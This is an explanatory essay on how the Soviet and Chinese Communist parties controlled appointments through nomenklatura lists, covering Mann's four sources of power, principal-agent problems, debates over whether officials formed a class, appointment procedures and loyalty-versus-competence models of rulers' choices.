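# Cadre and nomenklatura systems: how party-states staffed every institution, and whether AI could replace the officials

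## Cadres, party-states and the four kinds of power

A nomenklatura system, or cadre system, is a ruling Communist party's way of choosing, moving and dismissing the people who run a country's institutions. It took shape in Soviet Russia during the civil war after the 1917 revolution and lasted there until the party fell from power in 1991. The Communist parties of Eastern Europe copied it, and China's party, which took power in 1949, still runs the country through its own version. The director of a steelworks, the editor of a newspaper, a general and a provincial governor all owe their posts to party committees, whoever formally employs them. The party can do very little without these officials, but it can never fully monitor their work. AI systems that can do office work now raise the question of how many officials the party would still need.

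A cadre is an official in a post of responsibility whose career the ruling party manages. In China the word (*ganbu*) can also mean any official. A party-state is a country where one party controls the appointments and policy of all major institutions. "Nomenklatura" originally meant a list of posts that nobody could fill without a party committee's approval. It later came to mean the people who held those posts, and Soviet citizens who complained about "the nomenklatura" in the 1980s meant these officials, who had special shops and official cars. The historian Moshe Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, notes that writers also used the word for the whole selection procedure. He adds that it became popular in Soviet studies only in the early 1980s, and that earlier historians had described the party's control of appointments well without it.

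### Four kinds of power

A party-state is unusual in how much power one organization holds. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political.

Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. The Catholic Church is an obvious example of an institution with this power. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Mann (1984) points out in *The autonomous power of the state* that General Motors rules the assembly of automobiles, and with it some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. Military power is organized, lethal violence, and its typical institution is an army.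 Political power is the regulation of life within a territory from a centre. A tax office, for example, can take a share of a person's wages at source with or without their consent.

Most social theorists treat the army as part of the state and count three sources of power. Mann counts four, ideological, economic, military and political, which give his IEMP model its name. Schroeder, in *The IEMP model and its critics*, calls the separation of military from political power the most distinctive part of the model and also a contentious one. The separation is worth keeping for party-states, because a party that controls the ministries but cannot count on the generals is in a very different position from one that controls both. The Soviet and Chinese parties each set up special bodies to watch their armies.

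In most countries different organizations hold these four kinds of power, and each can obstruct the others. Mann observes that companies, churches and armies can keep watch even on states they have propped up. The Bolsheviks, the party that became the Soviet Communist Party, removed such rivals one after another. *The Soviet alternative, 1918–1945* (Mann, 2012) summarizes the revolution this way: they seized the state, sidelined religion, abolished capitalism and introduced one-party rule. They also built their own army. The result was fused power, in which one organization holds all four kinds. This fusion is visible in a single appointment list from 1926, on which Lewin found the chiefs of three key banks, the commanders of military districts, the political police and the editors of the central press.

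Political scientists of the 1950s drew up a similar list. The totalitarian model of Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, as The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* summarizes it, included a small and highly centralized ruling party, an official ideology, and monopolies of control over mass communications, the military and the economy. Mann thinks that theories of this type exaggerate how effective such states were. He distinguishes two meanings of "a strong state". Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the territory. A Roman emperor had a great deal of despotic power but little infrastructural power, because people out of his sight were hard to reach. Modern capitalist democracies have the opposite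 combination. The Soviet Union was high on both, but Mann suspects that it gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for its despotic power, and he points out that Britain, where despotic power was weak, mobilized its society more fully in the Second World War than the Soviet Union did.

When the four kinds of power are fused, people still disagree, but they compete for power inside the party-state. An editor fired in London can look for another publisher, start a magazine or go into politics, whereas a Soviet editor who lost the party's confidence lost the confidence of every employer at once. Mann argues that in a state of this type all significant social power has to pass through the state's chain of command, so competing groups gain nothing by building strength outside it and try to capture part of it instead. He describes Soviet "liberals", "technocrats" and the bloc of the military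 and heavy industry as all drawn toward the Presidium, the small committee at the top of the party, better known as the Politburo.

Mann wrote that he did not pretend to know whether the state then stood above society and coerced it, or was the place where the strongest social forces struck bargains and imposed them on everyone else.

### Party bodies beside state bodies

Party-states kept governments that look ordinary enough on paper, with ministries, councils, courts and mayors. Beside each of these sat a party body that settled the policy and approved the people. The pairing ran from the capital down to the shop floor, and a simplified map of it looks like this:

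| Level | Soviet party body | Soviet state body | Chinese party body | Chinese state body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Politburo and Central Committee | Council of Ministers | Politburo and Central Committee | State Council |
| Republic (USSR) or province (China) | Republic's central committee | Republic's council of ministers | Provincial party committee | Provincial government |
| Region (USSR) or large city (China) | Regional party committee | Executive committee of the regional soviet (council) | City party committee | City government |
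| District (USSR) or county (China) | District party committee | Executive committee of the district soviet | County party committee | County government |
| Workplace | Party organization in the factory | Factory director | Party committee or branch in the firm | Firm's management |

The map leaves out some irregularities. Russia, by far the largest Soviet republic, had no party central committee of its own for most of the period, and its regional committees answered directly to the Central Committee of the whole Soviet party. The Central Committee formally led the party between congresses, but it was a large assembly that met a few times a year. In practice, its secretaries and permanent staff managed appointments, and "the Central Committee decided" usually means that they did.

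At each level, the party body outranks its government counterpart. In a Chinese province, the party secretary ranks above the governor, who is normally also a deputy secretary on the party committee. The governor therefore takes part, with his superior present, in decisions he will have to carry out. A Soviet regional secretary had much the same relationship with the chairman of the regional soviet's executive committee. Chinese ministries, state banks and official associations also have a party core group, a small internal party body that decides the institution's main appointments. Its members are mostly the institution's own top managers, so the same few people may hold one meeting as a bank's leadership and another as its party core group.

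This means an official answers to two authorities. The head of a county education office, for example, receives instructions about curricula from the provincial education department, but the county party committee controls the official's career, including promotions. That gives the committee an advantage when their demands conflict.

On paper, authority often came from below, since members elected their committees and committees elected their secretaries. Lewin describes how this declined during the civil war, when experienced people were scarce. When a local organization needed a secretary, higher party bodies would send one, and the organization would promptly elect him. This practice continued after the emergency ended.

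### The principal-agent problem

Sending a trusted person to run a distant province creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. One person (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act for them, but the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does.

A car owner faces this problem when a mechanic says her brakes need replacing. The owner wants a safe car at a low price, the mechanic would like to sell a set of brakes, and only the mechanic has inspected the old ones. The owner can ask a second garage, insist on seeing the old parts, read other customers' reviews, or go to a cousin who knows about cars and has no reason to cheat her. None of these defences is perfect, and all take time or money.

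In a party-state, the problem repeats at each level of the hierarchy. The leaders in the capital are principals to a provincial secretary, who is a principal to the city secretaries, and so on down to the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that each level passes on and carries out nine tenths of what it hears from above. With five levels there are four handovers, so about two thirds of the original instruction reaches the bottom (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Reports going up pass through the same officials, who are then describing their own work.

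Fused power also weakens a ruler's checks on officials. A second opinion is useful because it is independent of the first. But if a ruler doubts a provincial secretary, the local newspaper, court, statistics office and bank offer little independent check, because the party appointed their heads, often on that same secretary's advice. The ruler must rely mostly on choosing officials who share the ruler's aims, so that there is less to check.

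Stalin said nearly the same thing at the party congress of 1923. He wanted cadres who could understand directives and carry them out, and who would accept them "as their very own", in Lewin's translation. He therefore wanted every nominee studied in minute detail. Lewin infers that if everything depends on the people who carry out a policy, the policy itself can never be at fault, and each failure becomes evidence against somebody. He sees the later purges as already implicit in this view.

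### Caste, class or elite

Critics of the Soviet Union, many of them Marxists, spent half a century arguing about what these officials were. Whether to call them a class mattered to Marxists because a class, in the strict sense, has a particular relation to the means of production. Feudal lords hold land and capitalists hold factories, but Soviet law recognized no private owners of factories.

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and lost to Stalin in the struggle to succeed Lenin, called the bureaucracy a caste rather than a class in *The Revolution Betrayed*, which he finished in exile in 1936. It lived well off the state's property and nobody controlled it, but its members held no shares and could not leave their positions to their children. He thought this made them insecure, and he predicted that they would one day try to turn their privileges into real property. Christian Rakovsky,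 his ally in the opposition, had already analysed the officials in texts of 1928 and 1931. As Lewin notes, Rakovsky also avoided the word "class" and wrote of a ruling stratum or elite.

Milovan Djilas argued that Communist party officials were a class, a conclusion Trotsky had refused to draw. Djilas had been among the most powerful men in Communist Yugoslavia before he broke with its leadership, and *The New Class* (1957) was published in New York while he was in prison at home. He argued that to own something is to use it, enjoy it and dispose of it. Because party officials did all of this with nationalized property, he reasoned, they owned it collectively, whatever the law said, and that ownership made them a class.

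Michael Voslensky, a Soviet scholar who had settled in West Germany, identified the ruling class with the people in the listed posts. His book *Nomenklatura* came out in English in 1984 with a preface by Djilas. In it he argued that these people had the use of property because they had power, which reversed the usual Marxist account of capitalists as having power because they own property.

Daniels (1985) mentions three Hungarian dissidents who reached a similar verdict, describing Soviet society as neither capitalist nor socialist but a unique system resting on class rule by a bureaucracy. He also records that China had begun explaining Soviet behaviour by the expansionist interests of a "bureaucratic class". The Chinese party made this charge while filling posts at home in much the same way, which lends some support to Lewin's view that "ruling class" served Djilas and Voslensky mainly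 as an "ideological teaser". In Lewin's account, they wanted to turn the Soviet Union's own Marxist vocabulary against it and would not have applied the term to other countries.

Lewin concedes that a polemical label can still be correct, but he faults these writers for not explaining what "class" adds. A class is larger than an elite, may contain several elites, and needs a broad social base with supporters around it. He thinks that if anyone had defined the term properly and followed the group over time, they would have been justified in calling it a ruling class of a peculiar kind at some stage after Stalin's death.

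He also objects to treating the appointment lists as the secret of the regime. He says that no single factor explains the system and that understanding it requires several. He sees the lists as one device in a longer process in which administrators took power, until the senior officials whom the party meant to control had become a power structure of their own. This seems right, and it is a useful warning against explaining everything in Soviet or Chinese history by who signed the appointments.

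The dispute over terms also raises practical questions, the first of which is ownership. In the older empires that Mann studied, the state's agents kept turning its resources into private wealth, through land grants, tax income and the profits of office. Writing in 1984, he wondered whether a state that controlled every institution had ended this, because it could now keep what it acquired. It had not. Within a decade, as the Soviet Union broke up, many officials and factory directors became owners of the enterprises they had managed. On this point Trotsky's prediction has held up better than Djilas's account. Djilas could have said that the officials were only registering what was already theirs, but people do not usually rush to get legal title to things they securely possess.

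Officials' power was only partly hereditary. They could pass on schooling, connections and a good name, but their posts went back to the party, which could also end the careers of children who had benefited from these advantages. Xi Jinping and Bo Xilai are both sons of vice-premiers. Bo rose as far as the Politburo, but he lost his posts in 2012 and received a life sentence the following year.

Mann takes two tests from Marx. A class "in itself" shares an objective position, and a class "for itself" also has some degree of collective organization. Soviet officials arguably passed the first test. The second is harder, because their only organization was the party, in which each of them depended on the committee above, and party rules had forbidden organized groups among members since 1921. Unless they organize, officials who hold their posts at a committee's pleasure can be removed one at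 a time, whereas owners can resist whoever comes to take their property. In the later 1930s Stalin had officials exiled, imprisoned and shot in enormous numbers, including the staff of the departments that handled appointments. They found no way to stop him, which makes it hard to call them a ruling class in those years. By 1964 the Central Committee was able to vote his successor Khrushchev out of office, and the leaders who followed mostly left officials in their posts for years. Whether Soviet officials were a ruling class may therefore depend on the date, as Lewin suggests.

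## How a post was filled

The appointment lists grew out of a shortage of people. During the civil war the Bolsheviks had far more posts than members they trusted to fill them, and the party's central offices kept moving experienced people between fronts and provinces. To do this, the offices had to know which members the party had. Early in 1919 an official named S. G. Uralov drew up a chart of the party's members, sorted by province, front, profession, education, class and years of membership. Pivovarov, in *Sources for the Study of the Main and Register-Reserve Nomenklatura*, counts it among the first attempts at a general record of this kind. That April the Central Committee set up a registration and distribution department, usually known by its Russian abbreviation, Uchraspred, to keep such records and send people to jobs.

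The department got busier after the emergency passed. By Lewin's figures, it placed 10,351 officials in all of 1922 and 12,227 in the last eight months of 1923 alone. Lenin told the party congress of March 1922 that the Central Committee could not direct policy if it lost the right to assign people. Days later the party made Stalin its General Secretary, a new post whose duties included supervising work with cadres. Pravda announced the appointment in a brief notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), and the job looked like routine administration.

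In April 1923 the next congress told the Central Committee to choose leaders for the soviets, the economy and the cooperatives as well as the party. Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, two of Stalin's close associates, led a commission that worked out the rules. The same year the Orgburo, the Central Committee's bureau for organization and staffing, approved the first 12 lists of posts, according to *The Nomenclature Policy of the Central Committee* (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov, 2018). Until then Uchraspred had mostly placed people as the need arose. The lists gave the party ongoing authority over particular posts, whoever held them, and both appointments and dismissals had to go through the right party office.

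The central lists were short at first. In mid-1926 they held 641 top posts in party and state agencies and 894 seats on elected boards and councils, or 1,535 in all. The party never published the lists. Two senior economic administrators, Bogdanov and Piatakov, accepted a central list but disputed how many posts belonged on it and wanted more say over their own staff.

The work was disorderly despite the lists. Tens of thousands of people passed through Uchraspred's corridors waiting for an appointment, a travel pass or instructions. Many were there for posts that were not on the central lists. Party members compared the place to a labour exchange. At a meeting in December 1926, one speaker asked how anybody could gain experience when the party had moved almost all its activists around within two years.

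### Three kinds of decision

From November 1925 every regional party committee had to keep its own list, and cities, districts and ministries came to keep lists too. This raised the question of which body made the final decision on each post, and Lewin describes three arrangements. For some posts, the body that kept the list decided alone. For others, it had to negotiate with another interested body, such as a ministry. For the most important posts, it could only propose a name, and a higher body decided.

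The Moscow city party committee's list, as it stood in 1947, gives an idea of the proportions. It had 4,309 posts:

| Who decided | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The city committee's own bureau | 2,727 | 63% |
| The city committee's cadre department, after negotiation | 708 | 16% |
| The Central Committee, which gave final approval | 874 | 20% |

The Central Committee divided its own list in a similar way among the Politburo, the Secretariat and the cadre department. Pivovarov also distinguishes a main list from a "register and reserve" list. One of the top party bodies had to confirm each appointment on the main list by a formal decision, while the Central Committee's staff only had to be notified of appointments on the other.

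When a ministry needed a new head for one of its main directorates in 1947, the minister usually had somebody in mind, and the rules allowed him to propose a name. The proposal went to the Central Committee's cadre department, which held the files and was supposed to check the candidate. If the minister also wanted to remove the present head, the department had to handle the dismissal and the replacement together. It then sent the case up to whichever body made the final decision. When a ministry and a party committee wanted different people, each could send its own proposal to the Central Committee and ask it to arbitrate. After the appointment, the ministry had to send the department an assessment of the new head at least once a year.

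The ministry also could not dismiss an official from a listed post without the party's approval. *Nomenklatura* (Harasymiw, 1969) quotes a 1962 Soviet handbook in which two party writers explained that a Communist who runs an enterprise may not release anyone from a listed post without the party body's decision. A factory director therefore could not appoint or dismiss his chief engineer on his own authority if the post was on a party list.

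Lewin thinks that in most cases the centre had a monopoly on approving candidates but did not choose them itself. Heads of agencies suggested candidates even for posts on the Central Committee's own list, and many knew how to fight for their choice. The centre was more likely to send in its own person when a ministry had failed badly or an agency was new. The volume of business alone makes Lewin's view plausible. In the second half of 1947 there were 2,940 appointments and 2,166 dismissals on the central list, about 28 a day including weekends, and no group of party secretaries could have known that many people. Still, a veto influences choices even when nobody uses it, because a minister who expects a refusal will propose someone else.

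### China's version and the reform of 1984

China's party had a Soviet-style system in place by 1955. The political scientist John P. Burns reconstructed it in *Problems of Communism* (1987), largely from a collection of personnel documents published by the country's central bank, the People's Bank of China.

The original rule gave each party committee control of appointments at the two levels below it. The Central Committee in Beijing approved the leaders of each province and of its prefectures, the level between province and county. The province also controlled appointments in its prefectures, so one post could appear on two lists. The system largely broke down in the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when the party turned on many of its own officials. The Chinese press did not mention the Organization Department between 1967 and 1972. In 1980 the Central Committee reissued its list and reaffirmed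 the two-level rule.

By 1983 Beijing was managing about 13,000 cadres. A leading figure at the centre or a vice-premier was supposed to personally approve any change in the more senior posts, which were graded "A". Provincial committees tended to ignore the regulations. Burns thinks the centre could not manage so many people and that many provinces had come to see its approval as a formality. Beijing also sometimes mistakenly overruled local recommendations because it knew too little about local needs.

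In August 1984 the party changed the rule so that each level controlled appointments only one level down, and appointments in the prefectures passed to the provinces. It also split the central list in two. Nobody could take or leave a post on the first list without the Central Committee's prior approval. The second list held tens of thousands of posts, mostly just below those on the first. For these, the party body in charge could act without prior approval but had to report what it had done. Every six months it also had to send in reports on the people holding these posts, with ten copies for the Organization Department.

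In 1979 the central list covered posts at the People's Bank down to the deputy heads of its bureaus, the heads of its provincial branches and the managers of its printing works. The 1984 list covered only the bank's top leaders, the members of its party core group, and the heads of its political department and its discipline inspection group, which investigated misconduct. Burns calculates that the number of the bank's posts on the list fell by at least 87%.

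A deputy head of a bureau at the bank's headquarters was among the officials who moved from Beijing's approval list to the report-only list. Burns uses this post to explain the new procedure:

1. The head of the bureau picks a candidate from the reserve list for the post. The list would include the heads of the divisions within the bureau, perhaps a deputy division head, and one or two outsiders.
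2. He sends his recommendation both to the bank's party core group and to the bank's headquarters.
3. The party core group reviews the candidate, approves the appointment and notifies the bank's personnel bureau.
4. The personnel bureau notifies headquarters, which makes the formal appointment.
5. The party core group reports the appointment to the Central Committee's Organization Department.

Burns based this account on the party's rules rather than a real case, so it leaves out any lobbying beforehand. But it shows that the party core group made the decision and headquarters only made it official.

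The older procedure for appointing the head of a provincial branch was much slower. The bank's party core group recommended a name and discussed it with the provincial party committee until they agreed. The core group then asked the Organization Department for approval. Finally, the bank sent the name to the State Council, China's cabinet, for formal appointment.

The reform moved posts from higher party lists to lower ones without shortening the lists as a whole. Provinces also moved posts from their own lists to lower ones. Heilongjiang continued to manage 23% of the cadres it had managed before, Inner Mongolia 30% and Qinghai 50%. Burns suggests that poor provinces like Qinghai may have had too few party members at lower levels to take over the work.

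Beijing probably gave up less control than these numbers imply. Much of the approval it surrendered had been a formality, and it still appointed the members of the core groups who now made the decisions. Burns presumes that it could also step in on a report-only post if it wished. In 1987 the party congress endorsed going further by gradually abolishing the core groups. But after suppressing the 1989 protests, China's leaders concluded, partly from the results of the earlier decentralization, that the selection system was in serious trouble, according to *Strengthening Central CCP Control of Leadership Selection*. Beijing issued a new central list in 1990, and the core groups have survived.

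### Reserve lists

The bureau head in Burns's example could pick a candidate from an existing reserve list. Each Chinese party committee that controlled appointments kept a list of people it considered suitable for posts that might fall vacant. A lower body could propose somebody for a higher committee's list, and the name was added if that committee agreed. In the mid-1980s the party reported 1,000 reserves for ministerial and provincial posts, 20,000 at the prefectural level and 100,000 in the counties.

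Serving officials recommended many of the candidates. According to a 1983 Organization Department handbook, officials who failed to recommend qualified people harmed the party's cause. The party distrusted paper qualifications, which a charlatan might have, and wanted a recommendation from someone who knew the candidate. This was a sensible precaution, but it also made a career depend on being known to the right officials.

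Soviet officials also wanted a reserve of candidates but found it harder to build one. In 1946 Aleksei Kuznetsov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of cadres, complained that his department had no reserve for high posts. It usually took ten days to offer the leadership a candidate for a ministerial job, and Kuznetsov wanted a name the next day. The regions did somewhat better. Boldovskiy and Pivovarov report that regional committees and the central committees of the republics had 177,000 posts on their lists and 45,000 people in reserve, or about one person for every four posts. This casts some doubt on Burns's assumption that China's reserve lists must have been longer than its lists of posts.

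### Elected posts

Many listed posts were filled by election. China's national legislature formally elects the premier, the ministers and the head of the Supreme People's Court, and provincial congresses elect governors. Party rules required election organizers to send the nominees' names to the relevant party committee for approval before the vote. Burns notes that neither the state constitution nor the 1979 election law mentioned this step.

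In 1982 the Central Committee complained that it sometimes wanted to change a local people's congress's personnel decision but found this inconvenient because the congress had already voted and announced the result. The rule requiring approval before the vote let the party settle such disagreements in private.

The Soviet party had worked this way since the 1920s. In 1926, special commissions approved the candidates in advance for the 894 elective seats, which included places in the government and on trade union councils. Voters could occasionally reject a candidate. A party journal cited by Harasymiw reported in 1969 that members had rejected 534 candidates for secretary in the country's 350,000 primary party organizations, the small units in workplaces and villages. That is roughly one rejection for every 650 organizations. Some committees may have avoided putting forward people the members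 would not accept, so we cannot judge from this figure how much the members' opinion counted.

### The size of the lists

The Soviet central list grew unevenly. In April 1939, as Stalin's great purge was ending, the party began to review the whole list, and its new cadre department added ship captains, foreign correspondents of the state news agency and heads of university departments. The list grew almost sixfold in two years. Boldovskiy and Pivovarov suggest that the party may have been trying to include every post of any importance in the country. In June 1941 the department's deputy head, B. S. Revskii, sent the party's secretaries a draft that would have cut the list to 68,000 posts. Germany invaded thirteen days later, and the secretaries never approved the draft.

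Some of the figures below are counts from party archives and others are scholars' estimates, which deserve less weight.

| Date | What the figure covers | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Soviet central lists | 1,535 posts | Count (Lewin) |
| March 1939 | Soviet central list | 21,891 posts | Archival count (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov) |
| May 1941 | Soviet central list | 127,879 posts | Archival count, with an error of up to 10% (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov) |
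| April 1942 | Soviet central list | 32,342 posts | Archival count (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov) |
| December 1945 | Soviet central list | 54,047 posts | Archival count (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov) |
| October 1946 | Soviet central list | 42,784 posts | Approved list (Boldovskiy and Pivovarov) |
| Early 1980s | Soviet central list | 51,000 posts | Harasymiw's estimate, in Burns |
| Early 1980s | Soviet lists at all levels | about 2 million posts | T. H. Rigby's estimate, in Burns |
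| 1982 | Chinese lists at all levels | about 8 million posts | Rough estimate from the census (Burns) |
| 1983 | Chinese central list | 13,000 cadres | Official figure, in Burns |
| 1984 | Chinese central approval list | about 5,000 posts | Estimate (Burns) |

Lewin cites a draft listing 42,894 posts for 1946 and a later document listing 41,883, so "about 42,000" is a fair figure for the postwar list.

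On these numbers, the Soviet central list of the early 1980s was ten times as long as the Chinese list of 1984, and Burns infers that Soviet personnel management was more centralized. He is probably right, but the figures overstate the gap because they cover different kinds of posts. The Soviet list included senior military posts and members of the Central Committee. China kept its generals on a separate list under the party's Central Military Commission, and Burns thinks that adding both groups would raise the Chinese figure by several thousand. The Chinese figure also excludes the tens of thousands of report-only posts.

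Listed posts at all levels made up about the same share of the labour force in both systems, 1.5% in China and 1.5 to 2% in the Soviet Union. The Chinese figure is less reliable because the party had never published a total. Burns instead used the 1982 census count of 8.1 million "responsible people", more than two thirds of whom were in enterprises, service units and similar organizations.

In January 2026 the Asia Society Policy Institute's *IBB Elite Politics* put the number of officials the Organization Department manages at roughly 3,000, again excluding senior military officers. These officials run ministries, provinces, state companies, universities and mass organizations. The number is lower than Burns's 5,000, but this does not show that the party has cut the list since 1984, because Burns counted posts and one official often holds two, such as deputy minister and secretary of the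 ministry's party core group.

### Files and cards

The Soviet system relied on paper records. The central list was a set of printed booklets that named the posts in each ministry in order of seniority, from the minister down. According to Pivovarov, the department also kept a card index of posts, which showed who held each one and which were vacant. In 1923 the Central Committee's offices installed a special machine for the cards. Each official also had a personal file, with biographical forms, assessments of his politics and his work, copies of party decisions about him, and notes on awards and trips abroad. There were separate card indexes for people who knew foreign languages and for non-Russians.

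On 1 July 1947 the department held 59,516 active personal files and another 192,039 on people it had taken off its rolls. It had about 650 officials, or roughly 90 active files each, and they had to update the files after every transfer or dismissal. In the second half of that year they opened 4,090 files and cancelled 7,171. They also added 2,404 posts to the list and removed 2,171.

Confirmation often lagged behind appointment. In June 1946, 5,697 people, or 14% of those in listed posts, were working without confirmation, some of them for about a year. That figure understates how often the procedure failed, because most such appointments were eventually confirmed and so dropped out of the count. Boldovskiy and Pivovarov found that 68.8% of new appointments to posts on the central list in 1945 took effect with no decision by the Central Committee. In the first half of 1946, nearly two thirds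 of the people it confirmed were already in their posts, and had been for six months on average. Some ministries defied the procedure because they preferred to choose their own staff, but the department was also slow. By its own account, it often did little more than register moves that others had made.

Under Kuznetsov the backlog shrank, and by April 1948 only 5.6% of officials in listed posts lacked a decision. But a decision did not mean that anyone in Moscow knew the official well. Revskii had asked for a shorter list in 1944, writing that his staff spent so much time collecting documents on people the Central Committee did not need to approve that they could not properly study the ones it did need to know.

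## Choosing between loyal and able officials

A cadre department kept files on officials to judge whether the party could rely on them and whether they could do the job. After the revolution, few people met both requirements. Most of the engineers and administrators who had run Russia before 1917 were not Communists, and most Communists had never run a factory. A ruler in this position faces the loyalty-competence trade-off, a choice between able officials who may be dangerous and less able ones who are safer. The Soviet and Chinese parties tried to avoid the choice by educating loyal people for skilled posts and employing able but untrusted people in jobs with little power.

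### What the vetting looked for

The first check was party membership. Applicants to the Soviet party needed recommendations from established members and then served a probationary period as candidate members. Many had already belonged to the Komsomol, the party's youth league, where local officials could watch them at work. The party did not strictly require membership for a listed post, and in 1946, by Lewin's figures, 3.5% of the officials on the central list were outside the party. According to the 1962 handbook quoted in *Nomenklatura*, only "careerists who have wormed their way into the Party" thought such posts went to Communists alone. But more than 96% of the people on the Moscow city list in 1947 were members.

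Family background counted too, especially in China. From 1949 to 1978 the party officially favoured people from the families of workers, peasants, and revolutionary officials, soldiers and martyrs when it admitted members, filled school places and assigned jobs. According to Li and Walder's *Career Advancement as Party Patronage* (2001), scholars of Eastern Europe have mostly seen such policies as an attempt to help workers and peasants rise. Scholars of China have tended to see them as a cover for high officials who wanted to favour their own children, since most of these officials were senior enough to count as revolutionaries. The same policy could serve both purposes. In Li and Walder's survey data, which cover 1949 to 1996, people from these "red" families joined the party at nearly twice the rate of others of similar age, sex and education.

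By the 1960s China's party also had a system of personal dossiers and regular evaluations. According to research that Burns cites in *Problems of Communism*, committees discussed appointments and dismissals in secret.

The checks were often poor. In the late 1940s Soviet inspectors found that in 48 of 57 ministries and other agencies, the deputy ministers responsible for cadres did not interview candidates. The Central Committee's own cadre department had put forward people who had served camp sentences for Trotskyism. Kuznetsov, the secretary in charge of cadres, was annoyed that the secret police had called for their dismissal first, because he thought his department should have caught them.

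The qualities the party wanted also changed with its politics. The cadre department had preferred technically trained people for its own staff. But during a campaign against Western influence in the late 1940s, it turned to humanities graduates, who were more likely to notice a suspect passage in an opera or a careless biography of Lenin.

### Making managers out of workers

Around 1930 the Soviet leadership was building factories faster than it could find managers it trusted. It distrusted engineers trained under the tsar, and in 1928 it had put a group of them from the coal district of Shakhty on trial for sabotage. So it promoted workers, moving some straight into management and sending others to technical institutes first. Russians called them *vydvizhentsy*, "people pushed forward". Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964, belonged to this generation. He worked in a steel plant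 while he studied metallurgy, graduated in 1935 and was a regional party secretary by 1939.

Party members made up 29% of factory directors in 1923 and more than 97% in 1936, according to the sociologist Barrington Moore, cited in *Politics and Life Chances in a State Socialist Regime* (Walder, Li and Treiman, 2000). Some of that rise may have come from directors who joined the party to keep their jobs, so we can't tell from these figures how many workers replaced old managers.

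Promotion could also create loyalty, because the people promoted had little standing of their own. *Nomenklatura* quotes the historian Robert Daniels on the party's 1921 instructions for examining and promoting its workers. He wrote that the officials who rose under them ended up "owing their political existence to the Secretariat", even though the instructions looked like an effort to bring in new people.

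Party schools trained people for higher posts. The most senior was the Higher Party School in Moscow, which prepared party and state executives and the managers of the press and broadcasting, in person or by correspondence. Its programmes lasted two or four years, and serving officials could take refresher courses of about a month. It taught Leninism, party history and the current party line more than technical skills. Like a military staff college, the school more or less assured its graduates of promotion.

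In 1946 the cadre department profiled the officials on the central list and counted 14,778 engineers, or 35% of the total. Only about 8,800 of the posts were in industry, so thousands of these engineers must have worked in transport, the army, government or the party's own offices. Of the officials with only primary schooling, 70% had spent more than ten years in leading posts. The department claimed that long service made up for their lack of specialized knowledge. Lewin thinks the figure could support a less cheerful conclusion, and he is right, because some weak managers may have stayed that long only because nobody replaced them.

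Of all the officials on the list, 55.7% had more than ten years' service, so they had started before the worst of Stalin's purge, though many probably in much lower posts. These figures do not measure how well the officials worked, so they cannot show how much competence the party gave up for loyalty.

### Why a ruler may prefer the weaker official

Training more people eases a shortage of qualified officials, but an able subordinate can still threaten the ruler. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls their model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

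In the model, a vizier, the sultan's chief minister, has to decide whether to stand by his ruler or help a plotter. He gains if he joins a plot that succeeds, and he may lose his life if he joins one that fails. A vizier who cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one does best to stay loyal, provided that most plots fail. An abler vizier can wait for a plot that is likely to succeed and join it, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler even if he is no greedier. The ruler cannot easily solve this by promising future rewards, because he can deliver them only if he survives.

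A simpler calculation shows how the choice depends on what the ruler stands to lose. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that an able official's work is worth 10 to the ruler and that there is a 20% chance that he will betray him. A weaker official's work is worth 6, with a 5% chance of betrayal. Let L be the ruler's loss if he is betrayed, and assume that the ruler gets the benefit of the work in either case. The expected values are:

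- Able official: 10 − 0.20L
- Weaker official: 6 − 0.05L

A ruler who chooses the weaker official gives up 4 in work but reduces his expected loss from betrayal by 0.15L, so the weaker official is the better choice once L is more than about 27 (4 ÷ 0.15). If a betrayal also destroyed the value of the official's work, the threshold would fall to about 15. A ruler could sensibly appoint a brilliant minister of railways and a mediocre commander of the palace guard, because the commander could do him far more harm.

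Vetting matters a great deal in this example. If the ruler could use it to find an able candidate whose risk of betrayal was 10% instead of 20%, he would prefer that candidate to the weaker official as long as L was below 80.

The calculation takes the risks of betrayal as given, whereas in the vizier model they depend on the official's ability. Neither can predict a real appointment. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists described their model as a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no good for precise estimates.

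Egorov and Sonin later built a model that adds repression. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall, but he loses more if he does, because his victims may take revenge. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence, and his decisions get worse. Egorov and Sonin are trying to explain disasters that better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, the 1958 economic campaign that ended in famine.

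These two effects of repression push the ruler in opposite directions. In the invented example, repression that halved both officials' risk of betrayal would raise the threshold for L from about 27 to about 53. The ruler would then switch to the weaker official only if repression also raised his own possible losses above that level.

Armies are a hard case because a ruler needs generals who can win wars, and a foreign threat makes their competence more valuable. The Soviet police arrested the corps commander Konstantin Rokossovsky in 1937, during Stalin's purge of the army. In March 1940, just after a costly war with Finland, the authorities released him and gave him back a command. He became one of the leading Soviet generals of the Second World War.

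Rulers who face a threat from inside the country may still prefer loyal officers to able ones. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by not defending him against an uprising. Officers in a competent army have less reason to save him, because such an army often survives a change of regime intact. On this argument, rulers put competence first only when radical opponents threaten the whole elite, including the officers.

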